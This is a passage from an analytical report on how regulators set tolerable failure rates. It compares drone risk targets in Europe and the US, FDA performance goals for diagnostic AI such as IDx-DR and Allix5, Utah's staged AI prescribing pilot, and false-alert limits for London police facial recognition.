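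The Academies' committee wrote that "each of these numbers is a supposition", and that the figure of 100 failure conditions was hard to validate for new systems such as drones. Its account also mixes units, since the accident rate is per flight and the result is per flight hour. These are equal only if a flight lasts an hour.

The airliner calculation has an advantage over the drone version because it starts from the record of earlier airliners. Regulators could compare a new airliner with old ones that did the same job and carried the same kind of passengers. EASA kept the 10% share and the division by failure conditions, but it had no record of earlier drones, so it started from a death rate that JARUS had judged acceptable.

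For some light aircraft, the limit is one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. A part on a level VI drone must be 100 times more reliable than the equivalent part on one of these aircraft with people inside, which helps to explain the commenters' complaint. EASA replied that the limits for crewed aircraft mainly protect the occupants, whereas those for drones protect people on the ground and in other aircraft.

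JARUS has another method for drones, AMC RPAS.1309, which borrows a different number from crewed aviation, the accident rate. A drone must have accidents no more often than crewed aircraft of an equivalent category. JARUS argued that matching this rate would protect people on the ground well enough, because the risk to them should not depend on whether an aircraft has anyone on board. Light drones with no crewed equivalent must have no more than one accident per 10,000 flight hours, in line with the least strict target for crewed aircraft. SORA's limit on loss of control is ten times stricter than this at level V and 100 times stricter at level VI.

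The methods diverge because crashes differ in how often they kill people on the ground. A JARUS paper that EASA cites found that, for crewed aircraft, the risk of a death on the ground was about one hundredth of the rate of fatal accidents. If a drone had one accident per 10,000 hours and one accident in 100 killed someone below, it would cause one death per million hours, which is SORA's target. But if every accident killed someone, as SORA assumes at level VI, the same accident rate would cause 100 deaths per million hours.

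Both methods aim to match the safety of crewed aviation. SORA is better for people under a flight path because it limits deaths on the ground and adjusts the allowed crash rate to the area. The 1309 method assumes that a drone crash is about as dangerous to people below as a light aircraft crash, which could be badly wrong over a crowded street.

### The American dispute

The United States has not yet settled its general rules for drones that fly out of their pilots' sight. Under the current rules, Part 107, most commercial operators need an individual waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for such flights, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

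In 2018 a National Academies committee blamed part of the delay on the FAA's culture, concluding that "fear of making a mistake" too often made the agency overly conservative about drones. Staff who avoided risk did well even when they were too cautious. The agency also asked for more flight data while refusing to allow the flights that could have supplied it.

The committee wanted the FAA to ask whether drones could pose no more risk than the background risks of daily life. It also wanted the agency to count benefits outside aviation. A drone that inspects a phone mast saves a worker from climbing it, and the committee would have allowed such flights whenever they reduced the total risk to society. For the lowest-risk flights, the FAA could require only insurance.

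The charge of excessive caution is fair where the FAA demanded evidence that nobody could collect. The committee's tests for an acceptable risk are less convincing. It observed that the FAA doesn't ground aircraft because of birds, although birds can bring them down. But the FAA can refuse permission to a drone company, which it can't do with birds. Adding up the total risk also hides the fact that the mast worker becomes safer while people in the street below become slightly less safe.

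In June 2021 the FAA set up an advisory committee on flights beyond visual line of sight (the BVLOS ARC), with a director of Amazon's drone delivery business as co-chair. Its *Final Report* (2022) recommended one limit for deaths on the ground and another for deaths in mid-air collisions. Both should be "no more restrictive than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation", which is mostly private and business flying. This wording would let the FAA set looser limits than general aviation's record, but not tighter ones.

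The recommendation gives no figure. The committee thought the FAA could easily calculate one from accident records, but the estimates in its own report vary widely depending on which accidents they include. One estimate puts the risk of a mid-air collision for aircraft flying by sight at one per 1.08 million flight hours. The committee based this on 11.6 collisions a year and a peak of 25 million hours, which gives one collision per 2.2 million hours, so it seems to have counted each collision twice, once for each aircraft. Either way, the rate is roughly five to nine times the European target for uncontrolled airspace. Another estimate covers only collisions between an aircraft flying on instruments and one flying by sight, in one class of airspace below 10,000 feet. That rate is about four per billion hours, less than 1/200 of the first estimate.

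Members also disagreed about whether the limit should vary with the type of operation. Most wanted a single value for all operations because it would be simpler to apply, and their view prevailed. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported that 44 members supported the final report as written, 20 supported it with comments, 10 opposed it, 4 abstained and 8 submitted no ballot.

Six of the opponents, including the airline pilots' union and groups representing aircraft makers and helicopter operators, listed the target levels of safety among their objections in a joint statement. They didn't explain this objection in the statement, which was enclosed with a letter from AOPA (2022), the main association of American private pilots.

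Other critics objected to who was choosing the limit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in its dissent that industry representatives led the committee, set its agenda and "dominated in numbers" (BVLOS ARC, *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence*, 2022). The group's main concern was privacy, but it also complained that the committee refused to consider whether communities should have any control over the drones above them. EAA, an association of recreational pilots and aircraft builders, called the membership "heavily weighted toward commercial UAS interests". These objections weaken the claim that the limit reflects what the public accepts, since most of the people who made that claim stood to benefit from it, but they don't show that the limit is wrong.

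The FAA (2025) published its proposed rule, Part 108, in August 2025 and received more than a million comments. In its summary, the agency promises "performance-based regulations" but doesn't mention a maximum rate of deaths or collisions. According to CSIS, the requirements become stricter as the risk rises, with five categories of population density. For example, only drones flying in busy airspace around airports or over the most densely populated areas would have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

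CSIS criticised this use of population density. The number of people below a drone affects how much harm a crash will do, but it is a poor guide to the chance of hitting another aircraft. Low-flying aircraft may be common over thinly populated land and rare over a town. Europe handles this better by scoring ground and air risk separately.

The final rule is not yet public. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been under review since 10 July at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that checks major regulations. The FAA's legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December 2026.

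### Whether the public accepts the borrowed risk

The argument for a borrowed baseline is that the public accepts the risk crewed aircraft pose to third parties, so it should accept the same kind of risk from drones at the same rate. The BVLOS ARC called this "risk transference". Because people knowingly accept some risk for the sake of a task, the reasoning goes, they should also accept a new way of doing the task that is no more dangerous.

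The evidence that people accept the existing risk is that they put up with it. Starr made the same inference from behaviour about nuclear power, but it is weaker here. People who drive know that they could crash, but few people at home ever think about the chance that a light aircraft will hit them, so they may never have formed a view about it. The National Academies observed that the public accepts the higher risk to people inside private aircraft, probably because most of the public never flies in one, but this shows only that people tolerate a danger to others.

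Private pilots are a better case, because they choose to fly among other aircraft and know that collisions happen. But they accepted that risk under rules that require every pilot to watch for others, so if a regulator changes who must avoid whom, the old collision rate no longer describes a risk they accepted. The committee proposed such a change, giving drones right of way over low-flying aircraft that do not broadcast their position. AOPA objected that this "merely shifts risk to an unwilling/unknowing party". The FAA's proposal contains a similar rule, with exceptions around airports and over the most crowded areas, and in January 2026 the agency reopened comments on it.

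The committee's argument also conflicts with its recommendations. It held that people accept a risk in return for the value of a task, which would mean they tolerate more risk from a drone carrying a defibrillator than from one carrying a takeaway. Yet it advised the FAA to ignore the purpose of a flight and apply the same limits to all flights. It defended this as cautious because drones bring extra benefits, which should make people more tolerant of the risk. Drones may bring such benefits on average, but that doesn't give the people on a particular street a reason to accept a particular service.

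Taken seriously, risk transference would require the FAA to compare drones separately for each task, crop-spraying drones with crop-spraying aircraft and delivery drones with vans. The members who wanted different limits for different operations were closer to this reasoning than the majority was.

### Whether drones pose the same kind of risk

Drones are less dangerous than crewed aircraft in some ways and more dangerous in others. Many are much lighter, and the BVLOS ARC expected a collision with one to do less damage than a collision between two crewed aircraft. But delivery drones fly where people live, and they have no pilot on board to steer away from a playground if something fails.

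A limit on deaths accounts for part of this difference but leaves out injuries. EASA's guidance on SORA counts only fatal injuries, partly because authorities learn of almost every death. A light aircraft that hits a pedestrian will probably kill them, whereas a small drone may only break a bone or damage an eye. Two machines with the same death rate could therefore injure very different numbers of people. SORA also leaves out privacy and damage to infrastructure, although national authorities may consider them separately.

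Even for deaths, a fair comparison requires knowing how often a drone will go out of control and how often someone will be underneath. The committee noted that Americans spend only about 7% of the day outdoors and outside vehicles, so the number of people living in an area may greatly overstate how many a small drone could hit. During a parade, that number would be far too low.

The rate of crashes and flyaways is also uncertain. In 2018 the National Academies found that few if any of the factors in the FAA's risk assessments appeared to be based on empirical data, and EASA was still waiting for better accident records after its 2024 consultation. Until regulators have those records, they can't tell with much confidence whether a given drone meets the target of being as safe for third parties as crewed aircraft.

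### Why the same hourly rate can mean more deaths

The final step in the argument is to treat an equal risk per hour as an equal total risk, which would be correct if drones replaced crewed flights hour for hour. But drones are cheap, and the industry hopes to fly them in greater numbers than crewed aircraft and in places crewed aircraft never flew. American aircraft flying by sight logged about 20 million hours in 2018, according to the BVLOS ARC. At the European target of one death on the ground per million hours, those hours would kill at most about 20 people a year, while a billion hours of drone flights at the same rate would kill 1,000.

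The committee suggested checking the ground limit against road death rates. For a drone flying at 50 miles an hour, the European target of one death per million hours allows one death per 50 million miles. That is about twice the rate on American roads, which have about one death per 100 million miles. The road figure also includes drivers and passengers, while the drone figure counts only bystanders.

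A drone can take a more direct route than a van, but a van carries many parcels at once and a small drone may carry only one, so the drone may travel more miles per parcel. An operator may be far safer than the target requires, but one that only just meets it could make deliveries more dangerous than they are now while complying with a rule designed to match crewed aviation.

Even if every operator meets the hourly target, the risk to residents also depends on how much traffic passes overhead. A district of 1,000 people near a delivery depot, with an average of five drones overhead for ten hours a day, would have 18,250 flight hours above it each year. If every drone is exactly at the target, the district can expect about 0.018 deaths a year, and each resident's yearly risk is about 1 in 55,000, some 36 times the American objective for prompt deaths near a nuclear plant. If a single drone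 passed over for an hour a week, at the same hourly rate, each resident's yearly risk would be about 1 in 19 million.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have criticised drone rules because a limit on each flight ignores the combined risk of many flights over one place. The American committee wrote that the FAA may need to account for repeated or frequent flights over an area as traffic grows, but it proposed no limit for them.

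Nuclear safety goals have a similar problem, since a rule for each plant does not limit the combined risk from several. The problem is more pressing for drones because a delivery company can double its flights in a month and a competitor can start operating nearby, whereas a town rarely gets a second reactor.

A regulator could deal with this by limiting the yearly risk to each resident from all drones together. Someone would then have to count the flights of competing companies and divide the allowed risk among them. The FAA's proposal may help with the counting. CSIS reports that a companion rule, Part 146, would give the agency oversight of the companies that supply automated traffic data. Dividing the risk would be harder, because the first company to arrive could use most of it on takeaway deliveries and leave too little for a later one carrying medicines. The regulator would therefore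 have to judge what each service is worth to the people its drones fly over.

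## New medical devices: performance goals and patients' own trade-offs

A medical device mostly puts at risk the patient it is meant to help, whereas a drone can injure people who get nothing from its flight. A medical device regulator can therefore weigh the risk and the benefit for the same person, and can ask patients how they would weigh them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried both.

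The FDA normally compares a new device with an existing one. Under the 510(k) procedure, the manufacturer names a predicate, which is a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device without a predicate automatically falls into Class III, and its maker must go through premarket approval or get the device reclassified.

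A company can use the De Novo route to get a new device reclassified. Under FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the company can apply after the agency has rejected its comparison with an older device, or straight away if the company finds nothing to compare with. The FDA puts the device in Class I if the general rules for all devices are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective, and in Class II if it also needs "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of product.

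FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* sets out the legal test. The controls must provide "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", and the device's probable benefits must outweigh its probable risks. The FDA declines a request that fails either part or has too little data to show whether it passes. The test sets no numerical threshold, so it could apply to an eye camera or to a mental-health chatbot, if the FDA treated the chatbot as a device. But a company running a trial must decide in advance what result will count as success.

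If the trial has a comparison group, the new device can be required to do as well as the old treatment. Without one, the company needs a performance goal, a fixed score that the device must reach. For a mature technology, this can be an "objective performance criterion", which RegDesk, a consultancy that summarises FDA guidance, describes as a numerical target taken from past clinical studies or patient registries. Replacement heart valves are the usual example, because surgeons have implanted them for decades and know how often they leak, become infected or cause clots. RegDesk notes that only a few such criteria have been validated, since a technology has to be well developed before enough data exist. The makers of a new kind of device therefore need another source for their target.

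### IDx-DR and the patients who miss their eye examinations

Each year, more than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight to diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, and eye specialists know how to look for it. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. An FDA official gave a similar figure in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

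In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to diagnose patients without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and needs to see a specialist. Specialists already diagnosed retinopathy, but the device was meant for people they were not seeing.

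The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's answers. The majority grade was treated as the correct answer. IDx, the company that made the software, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

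The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. The published goals were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The company had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. The main analysis, which corrected the specificity for this, gave a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

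Abràmoff and colleagues wrote that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but their statistical test used lower figures. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The designers had assumed the higher figures when they calculated how many patients they needed. The lower end of the confidence interval is above both figures for specificity, but for sensitivity it falls between 75% and 85%. The trial therefore showed with the usual confidence that IDx-DR misses fewer than 25% of cases, but not that it misses fewer than 15%.

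### Where the goals came from

The FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, states that the thresholds reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The trial paper uses almost the same words. Neither document derives the thresholds from the harm caused by a missed case.

A stricter performance goal needs a bigger trial. The designers calculated that they needed 149 patients with the disease to rule out a sensitivity of 75% if the true sensitivity was 85%. On the same assumptions, they would have needed about 530 to rule out 80%. If one patient in five has the disease, they would have had to recruit roughly 2,700 people to find that many. So the miss rate the trial could rule out depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit.

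The company could have based its goals on specialists' performance. To put their result in context, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% or 73% of cases when measured against the same grading scale. They don't give these figures as the source of the goals. A goal of 34% would have allowed software that misses about two cases in three. All three figures are below 75%, so the trial held IDx-DR to a higher standard than the doctors in those studies had met.

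The device looks even better when compared with what happens in practice. Suppose 200 people have the disease, half of them see a specialist, and the specialist finds 73% of cases. Specialists would then diagnose 73 people, while IDx-DR would find about 175 if all 200 took the test. But some won't take it, and some who would have seen a specialist may not go after a reassuring result. A specialist also looks for other diseases. In the trial, the software did not flag six people who had a possible sign of glaucoma, about two of whom probably had the disease. The FDA requires a warning that the software screens only for retinopathy.

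A weak point in the FDA's weighing of the errors is its reliance on regular eye examinations. The agency reasoned that a missed case was not too serious because patients should still see their eye doctor as usual, and that a false referral did little harm because a yearly examination was recommended anyway. But the main argument for the device is that about half of these patients do not go every year, so the examination that is supposed to catch the software's mistakes may never happen for them.

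### What the rates mean for 1,000 patients

Of the 500 trial patients who did not come from the extra recruitment, 97 had the disease, or about one in five. At that rate, about 200 of 1,000 people would have it and about 800 would not.

| Performance | Missed cases | False referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in the trial (87.4% and 89.5%) | 25 | 84 |
| Exactly at the published goals (85% and 82.5%) | 30 | 140 |
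| Exactly at the rates the trial had to rule out (75% and 77.5%) | 50 | 180 |

The balance changes where the disease is rarer. If 12% of patients have it, the observed rates give 105 correct referrals, 92 false referrals and 15 missed cases, so nearly half of the people sent to a specialist would not need to go.

The missed cases were mostly the less serious ones. Of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, IDx-DR flagged 37. The FDA also pointed out that retinopathy progresses slowly, which leaves time for a later test to find what the first one missed. This is reasonable, but the software will probably keep missing a case until the disease gets worse. In a separate study, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 got the same result every time.

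### The first device becomes the baseline

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, the new device can serve as a predicate for others. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of software now lists products from AEYE Health, Eyenuk and Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx).

Digital Diagnostics used its own first product as the standard for an update. In 2022 the FDA cleared IDx-DR v2.3, which checks image quality in a new way. The company had tested it on the photographs from the original trial. According to the company's summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, sensitivity was 87.7% against 87.4% for the original, and specificity was 90.1% against 89.5%. The new version gave a result for slightly fewer people, 95.2% against 96.4%. The summary compares the two versions with each other and states no fixed goals like the earlier 85% and 82.5%.

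This is convenient, but small losses can add up. If ten successive updates each gave a result for 1.2 percentage points fewer people, each might pass as equivalent to the one before, and the tenth would fail to give a result for about one person in six. Digital Diagnostics avoided this by going back to the original trial, although the official predicate for v2.3 was an intermediate version.

AEYE Health's competing product, AEYE-DS, had to meet higher goals than IDx-DR. According to the company's summary on Innolitics, the lower end of the confidence interval had to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The goals for IDx-DR were 75% and 77.5%. In the results that the FDA had published for IDx-DR, the lower ends of the intervals were 81.9% and 86.9%, so it would have narrowly missed the new goals. Because the figures are so close, the new goals were probably based on IDx-DR's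 results rather than on the goals its own trial had used.

AEYE Health tested its software, AEYE-DS, on people with diabetes at eight sites in the United States and Israel. With one photograph per eye, the software flagged 53 of 57 people with the disease and cleared 370 of 405 without it. The lower limits were 83.3% for sensitivity and 88.2% for specificity, so it met both goals. In a secondary test with two photographs per eye, it met the sensitivity goal but missed the specificity goal, with a specificity of 88.6% and a lower limit of 85.2%.

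The FDA cleared the device anyway on 10 November 2022, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The instructions allow one or two photographs per eye. The agency did not discuss the missed goal in its clearance letter. In its summary, the company argued that sending too many people for an examination was an acceptable trade-off and "does not involve any risks".

The decision is easier to defend than it sounds, because a lower limit of 85.2% would have comfortably passed IDx-DR's original test. But it shows that a performance goal isn't a strict limit. It also involved a trade-off that is hard to see in the percentages. Compared with using a single photograph, adding the second found one more case among the 57 people with the disease and wrongly referred 11 more of the 405 without it. One extra case could easily be luck. If it isn't, someone has to judge whether finding it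 is worth 11 unnecessary appointments. Here the company made that judgement, and the FDA did not overrule it.

The original device is also the reference point for new hardware. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a cheaper, handheld successor to IDx-DR that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina than the "predicate" method. Its designers again consulted the FDA on what to measure. Expert grading has outlasted all of the performance goals. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) still compare AEYE-DS with a panel of expert readers, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

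### Predicting cancer from a normal mammogram

Expert readers can check a diagnosis of retinopathy because the disease is visible in the photograph, but they can't check the predictions of Allix5, software that the FDA authorised through De Novo in May 2025. Allix5 uses a routine mammogram to estimate the chance that a woman will develop or be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. Connie Lehman, the radiologist who founded its maker, Clairity, described the clues it uses as "invisible to the human eye" in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction*.

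Doctors could already estimate the same risk with models such as Gail and Tyrer-Cuzick, which rely largely on what patients report about themselves. Clairity's performance goal was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.64, based on published results for these older models, according to the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *Allix5*. The AUC is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly picked woman who will develop cancer than to a randomly picked woman who won't. A coin toss would score 0.5. Like the drone targets, this baseline is borrowed, but it comes from tools much more similar to the new device.

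Clairity ran the software on 77,511 old mammograms from 44,112 women and checked which women had developed cancer. The AUC was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.69 to 0.72). But about a quarter of the mammograms that counted as positive came from women who already had cancer, which doctors confirmed soon after the scan. Without those women, the AUC was 0.66, which is only slightly above the goal but is the fairer measure of a tool meant to predict future cancer.

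Meeting the goal by matching the older models shows that the software is no worse than what doctors already use, but not that either is good enough to guide a woman's care. The comparison also relied on published figures from other groups of women, and a model's AUC can change with the mix of people it is tested on.

The FDA had a better argument for tolerating a different kind of error, overestimates of a woman's cancer risk. Among women without a current cancer, the 10% with the highest scores had an average predicted risk of 8.7%, but only about 5.7% of them developed cancer. The FDA considered this acceptable because guidelines already recommend extra screening or prevention at a five-year risk of 1.7% or 3%, so a doctor would probably do the same at 6% as at 9%. This reasoning considers whether the error would change a doctor's decision, which the goals for IDx-DR never did. It is incomplete,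 though, because the FDA listed needless anxiety and preventive drugs among the harms of overestimating risk, and both could depend on how high the number is. The label warns doctors to treat scores above 5% with caution.

Results were weaker for some groups. The FDA counted acceptable performance in Black women as an advantage over the older models, which developers had built mostly on data from white women. But for Black women without a current cancer, the AUC was 0.63 (interval 0.59 to 0.66), so the software may do no better than the goal. The trial could not show that the software worked for women with breast implants, and the label has to mention this.

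The FDA (2025) wrote the lesson into its rules for this type of device, which require later manufacturers to justify their performance goals clinically, test across important groups of patients and keep monitoring performance once the product is in use. These rules are stricter than the controls for retinal software, which require confidence intervals but do not mention a performance goal.

### Asking the patients

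In the cases so far, a company or a regulator decided how many errors patients should tolerate. According to the FDA's summaries for IDx-DR and Allix5, neither application contained specific information on patients' perspectives, although the agency already had a method for collecting it.

*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) describes the first study designed to give the FDA's device centre numerical evidence of patients' preferences to use in its approval decisions. The FDA sponsored the study, which surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about weight-loss devices. The survey used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in their benefits, harms and other features (*Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments*).

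The choices show how much of one thing people will give up for another. Suppose a respondent picks a device that takes off 10% of her weight and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death over one that takes off 5% with no such risk. If she switches when the risk rises to 1 in 500, the highest risk she will accept for the extra weight loss is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. Researchers combine thousands of such choices to estimate the smallest benefit that would make a given risk worthwhile. They can make separate estimates for cautious patients and for those more willing to take risks. The FDA has used the results to work out how effective a new weight-loss device needs to be.

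In January 2015 the FDA approved Maestro, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in a nerve to the stomach, even though it had missed the goals of its main trial. Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reported that the agency relied partly on the survey, which found patients willing to take more risk in exchange for weight loss. RTI International, a research institute that worked on the survey, wrote in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* that nobody can tell how much weight the FDA gave it. The survey may have changed the decision or only supported one the agency would have made anyway.

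The method has spread slowly. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* found that only five completed decisions on devices had included such evidence by 2020. It attributed this to uncertainty about how to design the studies and a lack of standards for choosing among methods.

### Whether consent can set the number

The argument behind these surveys is that the people who will bear a risk and get the benefit are the right people to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile. If many of them would accept a certain risk for a certain benefit, a regulator has a good reason to permit a device that offers that exchange.

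This argument is stronger than the ones for reactors and drones because Ho and colleagues asked potential patients directly. Starr inferred what people accept from how they live, and HSE based its limit for the public on the risk workers put up with. The method also avoids a problem with the 1978 survey of the League of Women Voters, whose members could ask for more safety without giving anything up. In the discrete-choice experiment, people who chose a safer device usually had to accept less weight loss.

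Survey answers still don't count as consent, because nobody in the study was about to have an operation and people may choose differently when the risk is real. A regulator can use the survey to judge whether enough patients are likely to want the device, and each patient can then decide with a surgeon. The individual decision matters because patients disagree. If 20% would accept a risk and 80% would not, a regulator going by the average would have reason to refuse the device, but approving it lets the 20% have it and doesn't harm the others, as long as they can easily say no.

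Patients with few good options may accept a risk that they would otherwise refuse, much like a miner in a town with one employer. This is a reason to be careful about calling the risk fair, but a weaker reason to keep the device off the market, because a ban would take away one of the patients' few options without giving them a better one.

Patients can only weigh the risks they know about. A patient who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of death has not accepted a 1 in 100 chance, and for a new implant nobody may know yet which figure is closer to the true risk. A survey of patients can help to set the tolerable failure rate, but a trial is still needed to show whether the device meets it.

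Consent would work less well for IDx-DR than for Maestro. People who choose an operation usually know that it has risks, but someone who gets a negative eye test at a routine appointment may not know that the software misses about one case in eight, and won't notice if theirs is one of them. False referrals also take up specialists' time that other patients may need. Even so, a survey could have helped with the two-photograph version of AEYE-DS by asking people with diabetes how many unnecessary appointments they would accept for one more case found early, and their answers would have been better evidence than the company's opinion.

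When people can't refuse a risk, a survey can at most measure their opinion of it. Unlike a patient, a pedestrian under a drone's route has no surgeon to discuss the risk with and no consent form to decline, so majority support for drones would not amount to that pedestrian's consent.

### Loosening supervision in stages

When a doctor can check each decision, a regulator can require that check at first and collect evidence while the system is in use. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

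Doctors already prescribe for acne, so Utah could measure their performance as a baseline. It could, for example, have two doctors assess the same patients and check whether the AI disagrees with a doctor more often than the doctors disagree with each other. The early patients also face little extra risk, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches them. In contrast, clinics could use IDx-DR's results without a clinician looking at the photographs as soon as the FDA authorised it.

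Even with the stages, Utah needs to set a tolerable failure rate. If the physicians reject none of the first 100 prescriptions, Utah can be 95% confident that they would reject fewer than about 3% in the long run. After 500 without a rejection, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. Whether either rate is low enough depends on how much harm a bad prescription could do. A rate of 3% may be fine for a cream that irritates the skin but would not be for a drug that can damage an unborn child, which is a good reason to keep the list of products short.

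Staged release is also much harder when people can check the output only late or not at all. A doctor can judge an acne prescription in minutes. But if Allix5 puts a woman's risk of breast cancer at 2%, no doctor can tell from the mammogram whether that is right, and her clinic would have to wait up to five years to find out whether she develops the disease. Even then, one case proves little, because 2 in every 100 women with a correct score of 2% will develop it.

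## Searching everyone for a rare match: police facial recognition and Apple's photo scanning

When a facial recognition camera in London flags someone, police officers can usually check the match within minutes by stopping the person and asking for proof of identity. A wrong match is therefore much easier to find than a wrong forecast of breast cancer. But the person they stop never agreed to the check and gets no diagnosis or treatment from it. The system also has to examine thousands of other faces to find one wanted person.

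In 2021, Apple planned to search its customers' photos for known images of child abuse, which would also have meant searching everyone to find a few matches. The police and Apple each chose their own limit on false matches. According to published reports, the police limit is one false alert per 1,000 faces. Apple aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account.

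### The police limit and the score setting

Live facial recognition software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the London force's policy, the system produces an alert if the similarity score reaches a level that the police set in advance. Officers then compare the two images and decide what to do. If there is no match, the system deletes the person's biometric data immediately.

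The Metropolitan Police adopted the limit of one in 1,000 itself. The London Assembly member Garbett (2026) points out in *Live Facial Recognition in London* that no Act of Parliament specifically allows the technology. No Act sets an error limit for it either. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force publicly defends the system by citing its results in 2025, when more than three million faces passed its cameras and produced 12 false alerts. It doesn't explain there why one in 1,000 would have been tolerable, though that rate would have meant more than 3,000 false alerts from the same crowds.

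The limit is so loose that the score setting matters far more. At a higher setting, the system produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns forces not to focus too much on catching everyone on the watchlist, because this may increase false alerts. Forces can measure how many people the system misses by adding police staff to a test watchlist and counting how often it recognises them as they walk past.

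### The 2023 test

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the London and South Wales forces (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). About 400 volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds walked past police cameras, and the laboratory measured how often the software recognised them and how often it confused them with someone else.

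At a score setting of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers it should have recognised. At that setting, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, it falsely matched about one person in 6,000. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports no false matches at 0.64. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common, and the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others. At 0.6 and above, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups.

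Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, objected that the software was still biased and that the police controlled the settings meant to correct it. The claim of bias is too strong for the settings the force normally uses, but the concern about police control is fair. Biometric Update found no law or formal policy that fixed the setting. It also reported that Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the country's police chiefs, had suggested that forces could lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. That might be justified, but it could also bring the setting into the range where the racial differences appeared.

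London's cameras ran at 0.64 throughout the 2026 deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). They produced 17 confirmed false alerts by 16 October, although the laboratory test had found no false matches at that setting. The watchlists had also grown to about 18,000 people. If false matches rise in proportion to watchlist size, the laboratory's result at 0.6 implies about one false match per 3,300 faces. On this rough estimate, a setting of 0.6 would have produced about 1,400 false alerts over the same period and still met the limit.

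It is also unclear whether the system is biased in practice. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and that no imbalance was statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, and everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert, at least eight of the ten alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times.

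South East Londoner reports that the force attributes imbalances in its alerts to where it sends the cameras. This may be part of the explanation, but outsiders can't check it because the published deployment records give the number of faces scanned and not their ethnicity.

### False alerts per face and per alert

The force's records for 2026 list 295 deployments up to 16 October, which scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced 2,880 alerts, 17 of them confirmed as false. The false-alert rate is about one in 270,000 per face, or one in 170 per alert. Both rates look good, but in earlier years one looked good and the other looked bad.

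In early 2020, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, only one of them for a person the police wanted, according to The Verge's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. The false alert rate was about one in 1,200 faces, which is within the force's limit, even though seven of the eight alerts were wrong.

Critics have generally measured errors as a share of alerts. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who studied six of the force's trial deployments, reported in 2019 that they could verify only 8 of 42 alerts (19%) as correct. Big Brother Watch used a similar method for all the force's deployments from 2016 and counted 150 false matches out of 175.

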